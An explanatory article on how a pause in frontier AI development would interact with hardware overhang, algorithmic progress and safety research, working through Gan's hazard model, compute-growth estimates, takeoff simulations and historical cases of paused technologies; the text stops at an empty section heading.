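# Models of a pause in frontier AI development, with hardware overhang and safety catch-up

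## What does a pause stop, and what keeps growing?

A pause in frontier AI development is a rule that stops the development of more capable frontier models for a stated time. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them using very large amounts of compute (specialized chips and the data centers and electricity that run them). During a pause, those companies may still use their compute for other purposes, such as running existing models for customers.

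The main argument for a pause is that research on making AI safe lags behind research on making it capable, and could catch up if AI capabilities stopped advancing for a while. One argument against a pause is that factories would keep making chips during it, and companies could start using all of the new chips at once when it ended. Critics worry that this accumulated compute, called a hardware overhang, would bring a burst of progress faster than the progress the pause had stopped. Both effects could be real, and researchers have built a few formal models to weigh one against the other.

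### What a year would change

Suppose every frontier company stopped developing new models for a year and then resumed. Three things would be different when they restarted: physical compute, algorithms and safety knowledge.

Physical compute would almost certainly grow during a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that a frontier lab's compute doubles every six months, so it would quadruple during a year's pause. He cites a 2022 estimate by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues that the compute used to train machine-learning models had doubled about that often since the early 2010s. But the compute used in the largest training runs can grow faster than the total stock, because a company can give a larger share of its chips to one run. Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does, which requires investors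 to keep paying for chips as well as factories to keep making them. A company that expects to have no new model to sell for a year might order fewer chips.

Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capable models. A better training method gets the same capability from fewer chips, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the number of chips quadrupled during the year and the methods became twice as efficient, effective compute would rise eightfold. Algorithms are harder to freeze than the other stocks because much of this stock consists of ideas in researchers' heads, and researchers can test some of those ideas on small models with little compute.

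Safety knowledge covers ways of getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, of seeing what happens inside them, and of testing them. Safety catch-up is the growth of this knowledge while capability stands still, and a pause is supposed to provide it. How much it provides may depend on when the pause comes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and so gave alignment researchers little to study. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That may well be right, but, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

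### Designs of pause

What happens to each stock depends on what exactly the rule forbids, and proposals differ on this more than the single word "pause" suggests.

The narrowest rule is a ban on large training runs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the best-known example, the 2023 request by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under such a ban, a company could still buy chips, test new methods on small models, prepare training data, and have its existing models write research code. When the ban ended, it would have more hardware and a better training recipe for its first large run. This design seems the most exposed to an overhang, because both factors of effective compute keep growing.

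A stop to all capability research also forbids the small experiments, and labs must decide what to do with the compute it frees. In Gan's scenario, a lab working at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research.

One option is to let companies use their compute only to serve outside customers and require them to leave the rest idle. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, describes this rule in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post on domestic regulation. The rule is attractive because an inspector would have only one thing to check. The post identifies two ways companies could still advance. They might generate data before the pause for later training, and human engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. A company could also learn from its own customers' traffic, or pay an outside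 firm to produce training data on rented chips, and the group wants companies to agree to do neither. The larger drawback is that the rule makes no exception for safety research that needs compute.

The other answer sends the freed compute to safety research and leaves customers with their usual share. Gan derives this version from Amodei's argument that companies should spend the extra time on safety work. It looks better in theory but is much harder to enforce, because an inspector must confirm that the compute assigned to safety research is actually used for it. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, because most research mixes the two and genuine safety work can make models more capable as a by-product.

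Combining a pause with a halt to chip production would stop the physical part of the overhang from growing. A production halt alone would not pause AI development, because companies could keep developing models with the chips they have. The AI Futures Project lists compute supply among the things a government could act on, and mentions the US Defense Production Act as a possible way to do so. Gan does not examine a chip halt as a policy, but one of his calculations assumes that compute stays constant during a pause.

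| Design | Physical compute | Algorithms | Safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Grows | Grow, through small experiments | Grows |
| Stop to all capability research, safety share unchanged | Grows | Nearly stop | Grows at the usual rate |
| The same, with freed compute sent to safety | Grows | Nearly stop, apart from by-products of safety work | Grows faster |
| All compute serving customers | Grows | Cheaper ways of running models still appear | Grows more slowly |
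| Halt to chip production | Stops growing | Grow | Grows |

### Hazard arithmetic

Judging whether a pause makes the world safer requires adding up the danger over time, including during the pause. The usual measure of danger is the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's papers, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

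Take a hazard of 1 percent a month that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard H is the sum over the months, 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is

P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percent. The answer is a little under 12 percent because the hazard in the last month counts only if the world has survived the first eleven. With small numbers the correction hardly matters. With large ones it does. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.386, and cutting that hazard in half brings the probability down to 50 percent, where a naive halving would give 37.5. A hazard can also exceed 1 a month, which looks like a mistake until one remembers that it is a rate. At a constant 1.2 a month, the chance of catastrophe within one month is about 70 percent.

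Gan divides the hazard into two kinds, a distinction he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). State hazard is the danger of having models of a given capability. It accumulates per month, because continued use gives a model more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates per unit of capability gained.

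A hypothetical example shows why the split matters. Suppose development crosses some range of capability in ten months, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a step hazard of 0.3 for the whole range. Cumulative hazard is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 39 percent. If development takes twenty months instead, and nobody learns anything useful in the extra time, state hazard doubles to 0.4, step hazard stays at 0.3, and the slower pace raises the probability to 50 percent.

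A pause is the extreme case. While it lasts, there is no step hazard, but state hazard continues at whatever level of capability the companies had reached, and they still face the step hazard when they resume. If safety research progresses during the pause, both hazards will be lower from then on. This accounting assumes that a step of a given size is equally dangerous however fast a lab takes it. That convenient assumption is questionable for a lab that comes out of a pause with four times the chips.

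### Gan's model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* combines these pieces in a model of a single frontier lab under a regulator. It covers the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder (an AI that fully automates software engineering) to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both milestones come from the AI Futures Project. Gan measures capability, F, on an index that is 0 at the start of this period and 1 at its end, and counts time, t, in months from the start.

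The law for compute is

K(t) = K₀e^(Gt).

The lab's compute K grows exponentially at a constant rate G, with or without a pause. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year and eightfold in 18 months. The lab divides its compute into three shares: x for capability research, s for safety research and i for serving customers. At full speed these are 50, 5 and 45 percent.

Capability then advances at the rate

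dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε.

Here xK is the compute used for capability research, and ε measures how strongly research speed responds to it. Gan sets ε to one half, so research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Quadrupling the compute doubles the speed, and halving the compute reduces the speed to 71 percent. The factor φ(F) represents how much models help build their successors. With compute held fixed, this help makes research ten times as fast at the end of the 18-month takeoff period as at the beginning. Research compute also grows eightfold, which multiplies the speed by the square root of eight, for a total increase of 28-fold.

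Safety knowledge S grows according to

dS/dt = σ(F)y(s), with y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ)(s/s₀)^α.

The safety yield σ is the knowledge that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual share of compute, s₀, which is 5 percent. The multiplier y adjusts this yield for other shares. Gan sets both ψ and α to one half, so half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute (a lab learns something just by watching its deployed models), while the other half rises with the square root of the safety share. A lab that moved all of its compute into safety, twenty times the usual share, would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

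Under these choices, learning during a pause runs at half its usual rate if all compute serves customers, at the usual rate if safety keeps its 5 percent, and at 2.16 times the usual rate if safety also takes over the research share. In the scenario, a month at the usual rate removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard, a figure Gan fitted to a judgment by the AI Futures Project about how much a slower takeoff would help. A twelve-month pause would leave 60, 36 and 11 percent of later hazard in place under the three designs. The 60 percent figure is especially questionable because it depends entirely on the assumption that half of learning needs no dedicated compute. If that share, ψ, were zero, a pause with all compute serving customers would produce no learning.

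The multiplier also depends on the share of compute that safety receives, not the amount. If the shares are fixed, more chips speed up capability research but not safety research. This tilts the results toward pessimism about what happens after a pause, though Gan also runs a version in which safety research benefits from growing compute.

The law for the hazard λ brings everything together:

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt]e^(−S).

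The function h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. Multiplying k(F) by the pace of development gives a monthly figure. The last factor, the protection from safety knowledge, reduces both hazards by the same proportion. Adding about 0.69 to S halves them, which takes eight months at the usual rate of learning.

Gan then runs the laws on a scenario with these values:

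| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability under a cap on each company's risk | 40 percent | AI Futures Project's example |
| Delay a rival allows | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate |
| Frontier companies | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
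| Compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's choice |
| Shares for capability research, safety and customers | 50, 5 and 45 percent | Gan's choice |
| Response of research speed to compute | Square root | Gan's choice |
| Gain in research speed from better models | Tenfold by the end | Gan's choice |
| State and step hazard at full speed | Half each | Gan's choice |
| Safety yield | 8.3 percent of later hazard a month | Fitted by Gan |

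At full speed, capability rises slowly for a year and then very quickly. The lab does not reach the halfway point of the index until month 15.1, and it covers the whole upper half in the last three months. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end of the period, and three quarters of the total danger falls in those last three months. This timing follows from the model's assumptions. Gan chose the hazard functions so that three quarters of the danger would lie in the upper half of the capability range, and under the capability law the lab crosses that half in the last three months. The timing matters greatly for any pause, because waiting adds very little danger at the start of the takeoff period but is very dangerous near the end.

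The model's most important omission for studying overhang is a separate stock of algorithms. Research productivity depends on the capability of the lab's best AI model. A pause freezes that capability, so methods stop improving too, and any overhang consists only of chips. If human researchers kept improving methods during a pause, the model would understate what the lab could do when the pause ended. The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rule, and its main version doesn't count danger after the takeoff period.

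### Where the numbers come from

Gan's paper dates from November 2026, and no journal has refereed it. He says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code for the calibration and simulations, and edit the text, and that he checked all of its output himself. The paper's inputs are weaker than its algebra, much of which is short enough to redo by hand.

The five judgments that anchor the scenario come from one blog post by the AI Futures Project, written after what the group describes as the better part of a week of brainstorming. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It offers the 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent "for the sake of example", as findings that a panel of risk assessors might report. In the companion paper on compute allocation, Gan acknowledges that his numerical results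 are a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, not estimated probabilities. Still, running illustrative figures through differential equations and reporting the results to a decimal place makes them look firmer.

Other people put the danger far below 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, with medians of 5 to 10 percent. None of these is a forecast for an 18-month takeoff period, so they do not directly contradict the 75 percent, but the gap is large. In cumulative hazard, 75 percent is 1.386, about 27 times the 0.051 for 5 percent.

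Lowering the full-speed probability of catastrophe scales all the hazards down together, so proportional results mostly hold, but absolute reductions in risk shrink. In the companion paper, a rule that moves compute from customers to safety research without any pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the main scenario, and from 25 to 14 percent when the full-speed risk is 25 percent. Cumulative hazard falls by roughly half in both cases, but the gain drops from 24 percentage points to 11. A government would have to weigh the gain in percentage points against a year of delayed benefits.

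### The calls for pacing in 2026

The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28. Its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Simon Willison. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures. The letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026), and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. In September Amodei argued in his essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly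 reduce the risk, and added that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" while proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. President Trump rejected the September proposal, and China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has since backed outside evaluators inside AI companies, through an accord with the industry, and taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On December 2 thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that the labs were letting evaluators in but giving them less than the employee-like access the labs had promised.

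## How large a jump could follow a pause?

After a year's pause, progress might resume at its old pace, with every later model arriving a year late. Or labs might quickly return to the curve they would have followed without the pause, making up the missed year's progress in a short time. Zach Stein-Perlman describes these two simple cases in *Cruxes for overhang*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between them but says he doesn't know where.

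The size of the jump depends largely on whether a lab can make good use of far more compute than it has ever used before. Stein-Perlman imagines a training run of 10^28 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute). If a model trained this way now would be only slightly weaker than one trained with the same compute in a few years, chips are the main thing holding the lab back, and a stockpile of chips turns almost directly into capability. If it would be much weaker, the lab needs the intervening years of research, and a stockpile helps less.

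He gives reasons to expect less than full catch-up. A lab would do a 10^28 FLOP training run better if it had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, and a paused lab would miss that practice. Better models also help labs build the next ones by speeding up research, bringing in revenue and investment, attracting staff and generating data. A pause would weaken some of these effects more than others. A lab that kept serving customers would still earn money and learn from how people use its models, and its researchers would keep the AI tools they had. But they would lack the better tools that another year of development would have produced, which probably matters more now that AI systems do a good deal of the research.

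### The size of the overhang

Suppose a lab's physical compute grows fourfold in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective compute is then 4 × 3 = 12 times as large. If the pause also stops work on algorithms, effective compute grows only fourfold. If the pause stops chip production but not work on algorithms, it grows threefold. Forecasters often measure growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the three cases are about 1.1, 0.6 and 0.5 orders of magnitude.

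Estimates of the real growth rates vary widely. The best chip counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. For algorithms, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about 3.5-fold a year. Tom Davidson's older report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which simulates how fast AI might go from useful to transformative, puts it at roughly a doubling each year.

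| Quantity | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3-fold | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | About 4-fold | Epoch AI |
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency, older estimate | About 2-fold | Open Philanthropy |
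| Algorithmic efficiency, newer estimate | About 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues |

If computing power from chips grows 2.5-fold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2-fold, effective compute grows fivefold; if they grow 4-fold and 3.5-fold, it grows fourteenfold. The figures for algorithms are less certain, because researchers can count chips but have to infer efficiency from how well models perform. Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months matches OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025. That is faster than the world's stock of chips is growing, so a lab can keep it up only by taking a growing share of that stock.

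A lab can also give its training runs a larger share of its chips, with or without a pause, but a pause leaves it more room to do so. If a rule requires a lab to use all its compute to serve customers, the whole stock becomes available for training when the rule ends. How easily the lab could reassign it is less clear. Gan cites a 2026 filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and other uses. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it may hold leased infrastructure that suits them poorly. Customers would also be paying for the compute during the pause, so a lab that moved it to training would lose that revenue.

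### Would chips keep accumulating?

These rates come from years in which labs were racing. A pause might slow them.

According to Epoch AI, investors in AI tend to scale up in steps. They pay for more compute, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to pay for more. During a pause, they would have no new products to judge by. The pause would add to a slowdown that Epoch AI already expected in 2025, because larger projects take longer to build. It estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year, building a data center costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion at the time and growing 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms. At that rate it would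 be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer lead times move the date to about 2035.

The estimate is loose. The institute notes that xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years, and that government backing or automated construction could shorten other projects. As of October 2026, Epoch AI still found that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months, a slower pace than in the surge of 2023.

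Lead times would also delay a pause's effect on deliveries. A data center begun a year before the pause would probably open during it, since the company would already have spent most of the money. Lower spending would reduce deliveries later, perhaps after development had resumed.

Even a marked fall in demand would leave an overhang, because the stock of chips grows as long as buyers keep adding to it. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year for some time, a year's sales at today's rate amount to about 92 percent of the existing stock. If sales stopped growing on the first day of a pause but did not fall, the stock after a year would be about 1.9 times as large, compared with 2.5 times under continued growth. If sales fell by half on the first day, it would still be nearly 1.5 times as large. These estimates ignore chips that wear out.

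A lab that had cut its own chip orders could try to rent chips from others when the pause ended, since frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI points out. But it could do that quickly only on a small scale. According to the institute's table of lead times, a lab could spend up to about $30 million on renting chips almost immediately, which is far less than a frontier lab spends.

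### Do algorithms need compute to improve?

If better algorithms come mainly from experiments, a rule that takes away compute for capability research also stops algorithms from improving, so the overhang consists mainly of chips.

Whitfill and colleagues build a model in which compute is the only input that matters. They want to forecast the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organization METR. It is the length of software task, in the time a human needs, that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

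Y = F(AC) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ.

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so AC is effective compute. E is the compute a lab spends on experiments. The exponent λ sets how strongly algorithmic progress responds to E, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as the easy ones run out. After an adjustment period, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and the paper derives from this that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

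The paper tests one implication of this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. If the theory is right, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, and 95 percent after correcting for models trained on an inefficient balance of size and data. The paper does not present this as decisive, because it covers only two families, many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line bends slightly at the top.

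OpenAI's own projections show its compute spending growing more slowly toward the end of the decade. With those projections as input, the model forecasts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than the plain trend implies. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. These forecasts concern a gradual slowdown, but the equations also apply to a pause.

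Suppose a rule stops all experiments for a year. E falls to zero and so does progress in algorithms. The chips are still there when the rule ends, however, and the lab can run experiments on four times as many of them. Take λ to be one half and choose β so that algorithms normally improve 3.5-fold in a year when compute grows fourfold. In the first year after the pause, algorithms then improve about 7.3-fold. The lab's algorithms were 29 percent as efficient as they would have been without the pause on the day it restarted. A year later they are 59 percent as efficient, and after two years 79 percent. So a pause that freezes algorithms need not delay them for good. (The value of λ here is only an illustration. Whitfill and colleagues expect adjustment to take months, which would make the recovery quicker.)

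The weak point is the assumption that researchers' labor does not limit progress. In an appendix, the paper adds human labor as a second input, so algorithmic progress depends on a weighted average of growth in compute and growth in labor. A year's pause might quadruple a lab's chips but would not quadruple its staff, so the recovery would be slower. If AI systems did most of the research, more chips would supply more labor as well as more experiments. The paper excludes an extreme version of this possibility, a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If this were possible, an unauthorized research program might make considerable progress during a pause without new chips.

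### A single large training run

In the most abrupt outcome, a lab puts its accumulated compute into one training run, and a much more capable model appears a few months after the pause ends.

The time-horizon equation gives a rough estimate of the jump. Suppose effective compute normally grows twelvefold in a year, and after a one-year pause a lab uses the full twelvefold overhang in its first training run. The resulting model would have the time horizon expected by then without a pause. At the 2019–2025 doubling rate, that is 3.3 times the horizon of the last model before the pause. If the pause froze algorithms and only chips grew, the factor is about 1.9. Neither figure would put the model above the pre-pause trend. People worry instead that the world would skip the intermediate models and lose the chance to study them.

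Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks than AI that could do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. A twelvefold overhang would cover about a quarter of those four orders of magnitude, and a fourfold overhang would cover 15 percent. If the gap is only one order of magnitude, the low end of his range, a twelvefold overhang would cover all of it in one training run.

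A lab would find it hard to do this in one step. Davidson's estimates of how much compute would have been enough to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms assume that experts first get two to five years to experiment with that much compute. Epoch AI likewise notes that it helps to know how well an algorithm scales before launching a much larger run. A better algorithm also makes new training more efficient but doesn't improve a model that has already been trained, so a lab has to train for months with new compute before it sees the benefit. A company banned only from large runs would get there sooner than one that had stopped all capability research, because it could have its data and training recipe ready.

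### Faster research after a restart

Gan's model has no separate training runs. Stored compute makes research faster, and capability climbs smoothly from where it stopped. This makes the model easier to analyze, and the size of the catch-up follows from two of his laws.

Putting the compute law, K(t) = K₀e^(Gt), into the capability law, dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε, with the research share at its usual value x₀, and moving φ(F) to the other side separates capability from time:

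dF/φ(F) = (x₀K₀)^ε e^(γt) dt, where γ = εG.

The left side depends only on how much capability has to increase, and the right side is the total research capacity a lab applies over time. So reaching a given capability takes the same total capacity whenever the lab applies it. Because compute doubles every six months and ε is one half, capacity doubles every twelve months. The total applied between two dates is therefore proportional to the change in 2^(t/12), with t in months.

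At full speed, the takeoff period runs from month 0 to month 18 and uses 2^(18/12) − 2^0 = 2.83 − 1 = 1.83 units. A lab that pauses for the first twelve months starts at 2^(12/12) = 2. It needs the same 1.83 units, so it finishes when 2^(t/12) = 3.83, and that happens at

t = 12 × log₂ 3.83 = 23.2 months.

The final milestone arrives 5.2 months late rather than 12, matching the figure Gan reports. The same steps work for every earlier milestone. If a lab at full speed would reach a milestone in month t₀, the paused lab reaches it in month t, where 2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 1.

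| Milestone's date at full speed | Date after a 12-month pause at the start | Delay | Speed relative to full speed at the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 12.0 | 12.0 months | 2.00 |
| Month 6 | Month 15.3 | 9.3 months | 1.71 |
| Month 12 | Month 19.0 | 7.0 months | 1.50 |
| Month 15.1 (halfway on the index) | Month 21.1 | 6.1 months | 1.42 |
| Month 18 | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 1.35 |

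When the lab restarts, it has four times the compute it would have had at the same capability without the pause. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, its research runs twice as fast. This advantage shrinks as the lab catches up, because its extra compute at each milestone comes from growth over the remaining delay, which gets shorter. By the final milestone, the delay is 5.2 months. Compute grows by a factor of 1.83 in that time, so research runs 1.35 times as fast as it would have without the pause.

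So the model falls between Stein-Perlman's two cases. The lab makes up more than half of the lost year but does not rejoin its old curve by the end. Development takes 11.2 months after the restart, compared with 18 for the full-speed lab. The lab crosses the upper half of the capability index, where most of the danger lies, in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. Whether a faster crossing is also more dangerous depends on assumptions about the hazard that this calculation doesn't address.

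Development after the restart is faster when the pause is longer. By the same formula, a six-month pause delays the final milestone by 2.4 months, and development after the restart takes 14.4 months. A two-year pause delays the milestone by 12.5 months, and development after the restart takes only 6.5 months. A longer takeoff period allows more time to catch up. If takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed, a one-year pause at the start would delay the end by just two months.

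The size of the catch-up also depends on the growth of compute and on ε, and neither is well known. If the lab's compute doubled every nine months, as sales of new chips do, research would restart 1.6 times as fast and the final milestone would be 6.7 months late. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, so that ε were 1, research would restart four times as fast, and the final delay would be 2.8 months. With no growth in compute, the lab would catch up nothing and the delay would stay at twelve months. (Each of these cases keeps the full-speed period at 18 months.)

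These figures all leave out progress in algorithms during the pause. If algorithms became three times as efficient, and effective compute replaced chips in the equation, research would restart about 3.5 times as fast (the square root of 12). The lab could also move compute from customers to research when it restarts. If it took all of its customers' compute and left its safety share alone, it could raise the research share from 50 to 95 percent and make research another 1.4 times as fast, for as long as it could do without the revenue.

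There is a further complication in the square root. Compute has two jobs in AI development, because labs use it to find better algorithms and then to train models with them. Gan's equation combines the two in a single exponent. Suppose instead that algorithms follow the law of Whitfill and colleagues, and that capability depends on the effective training compute a lab has accumulated. Compare two labs at the same capability, one with n times the compute of the other for both jobs. The better-equipped lab's progress settles at a pace that is faster by a factor of

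n^((λ+β)/(1+β)).

With the values used above for λ and β, four times the compute gives 2.6 times the pace, where Gan's square root gives 2. A lab cut to a tenth of its compute would slow down by a factor of about 4.8, compared with 3.2 under the square root. The exponent lies between λ and 1 (as long as λ is below 1). It is higher when ideas quickly become harder to find, because a lab then gains little from looking for better algorithms and depends more on raw training compute. Gan's exponent of one half could therefore be too low. But the formula assumes a constant ratio of compute between labs, and after a pause the ratio shrinks as the delay shrinks.

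### Simulations of takeoff

Several later takeoff models build on Davidson's. In his model, the effective compute in the largest training run is, by definition, software efficiency times computing power per dollar times the dollars spent on the run. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of these three factors. The time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them is the gap in effective compute between the two, divided by this growth rate.

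In a simple version of the model without any help from AI, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Growth slows to 0.4 once labs can no longer raise the largest run's share of the world's AI chips. Growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years. The full model adds bottlenecks that lengthen this to about twelve years, but it also includes AI automating research and the wider economy, which shortens it to about five. Davidson then varied the inputs at random over the ranges he considered plausible. The median result was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

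None of those model runs includes a pause. In many of the runs where the transition takes less than a year, the distance is short and the largest training run initially uses a small share of the world's chips. A lab can then cross most of the distance just by moving more existing chips into training. A pause on large training runs would preserve this room to scale up, and chip production would add to it.

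Davidson's identity also shows how a pause might raise the peak speed of a later takeoff, in addition to letting developers make up lost time. Suppose AI systems take over most research once effective compute has grown by six orders of magnitude from today, and better software can supply at most eight. Without a pause, chips and software might contribute three each, leaving five orders of magnitude of software improvement to find. If a pause holds back software while chips accumulate, chips might contribute four and software two, leaving six. AI systems that find a fixed fraction of the remaining orders of magnitude each month would then start out 20 percent faster than without the pause.

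There would also be more AIs, because a lab can run copies of a newly trained model on the chips used to train it. With ten times the training compute, labs usually make the model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much data, so the bigger cluster can run about three times as many copies. If research output grows with the square root of the number of copies, research would be 1.8 times as fast, and the two effects together would slightly more than double the peak speed. A surge of investment before takeoff would have the same effect as a pause on software, since it also brings the threshold closer through hardware.

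These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, which has weak points. The pool of undiscovered software improvements may not have a fixed size. Some improvements only become useful, or even visible, at larger scales, so a pause on training would hide them as well as postpone them. Extra copies of an AI researcher speed up research only if labor is scarce. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite, in which case the extra copies add nothing and the lab gains only from more compute for experiments. The argument also depends on the pause stopping software more than hardware. A pause that halted chip production but left algorithm research unrestricted would have the reverse effect, because the lab would reach the threshold with better software and fewer chips.

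Davidson's model omits some of the delays that would matter most after a pause, including the lag between developing an AI and deploying it. Its inputs include software and compute but not data. Davidson used his judgment to adjust his forecast for such delays and for sudden leaps that the model cannot represent. His median stayed at about three years, but his range widened at both ends, to 0.3 years at the tenth percentile and 20 years at the ninetieth.

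## Do past pauses show catch-up growth?

Another way to estimate the jump after an AI pause is to look at technologies whose progress stopped for a while and then resumed. Jeffrey Heninger did this in a 2023 post for AI Impacts and concluded that no other technology had built up an overhang during a pause and then grown unusually fast.

### Heninger's search

Heninger considered technologies that depend heavily on one input, as cars depend on engines and AI depends on chips. He looked for pauses that had an outside cause, such as a war or a new regulation, and during which that input kept improving. Some fields stall because their next step is technically difficult, then speed up when somebody solves the problem, but that kind of speedup is poor evidence about what would follow a ban.

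He took most of his cases from AI Impacts' own 21 case studies of discontinuous progress and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a product's average cost and the quantity produced. He looked through several hundred graphs for a steady trend, a flat stretch and then a burst of growth back to the old trend, and investigated the cause whenever he found this pattern. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

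Optical cables fit the pattern of catch-up growth best, since their performance stalled and then jumped back to the old trend. But the stall had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, and the generation after the stall needed three at once. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow progress, as engineers exhausted a design, and fast progress when a new design arrived. Heninger excluded both cases because their causes were technical. Alcohol in the United States was a closer match, since Prohibition banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods kept improving, but he couldn't find comparable cost data from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

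His closest case was the land speed record, where progress stopped in 1939. Someone set a new record in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, and then the record rose extremely fast for two years. The Second World War had turned industry to other work but had also produced the jet engine. Armed forces kept jet engines for themselves at first, and private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. The burst did not quite return the record to its old trend, and another pause followed.

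Heninger grants that this looks like an overhang. He gives it little weight because record-breaking cars have so little economic or military importance that few people invest in them. If they had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother. That reasoning applies poorly to a legal ban, which forbids everyone from using the new input, however much they want to.

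He also searched for a stricter pattern than the worry about AI requires. In Gan's model, for example, a lab that pauses for a year develops faster afterwards but does not rejoin its old curve by the end of the takeoff period. Land speed records followed roughly the same pattern. Of the several hundred graphs, the relevant ones are those where the pause had an outside cause and an input kept improving, and there were probably only a handful of these.

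### Why overhangs might be rare

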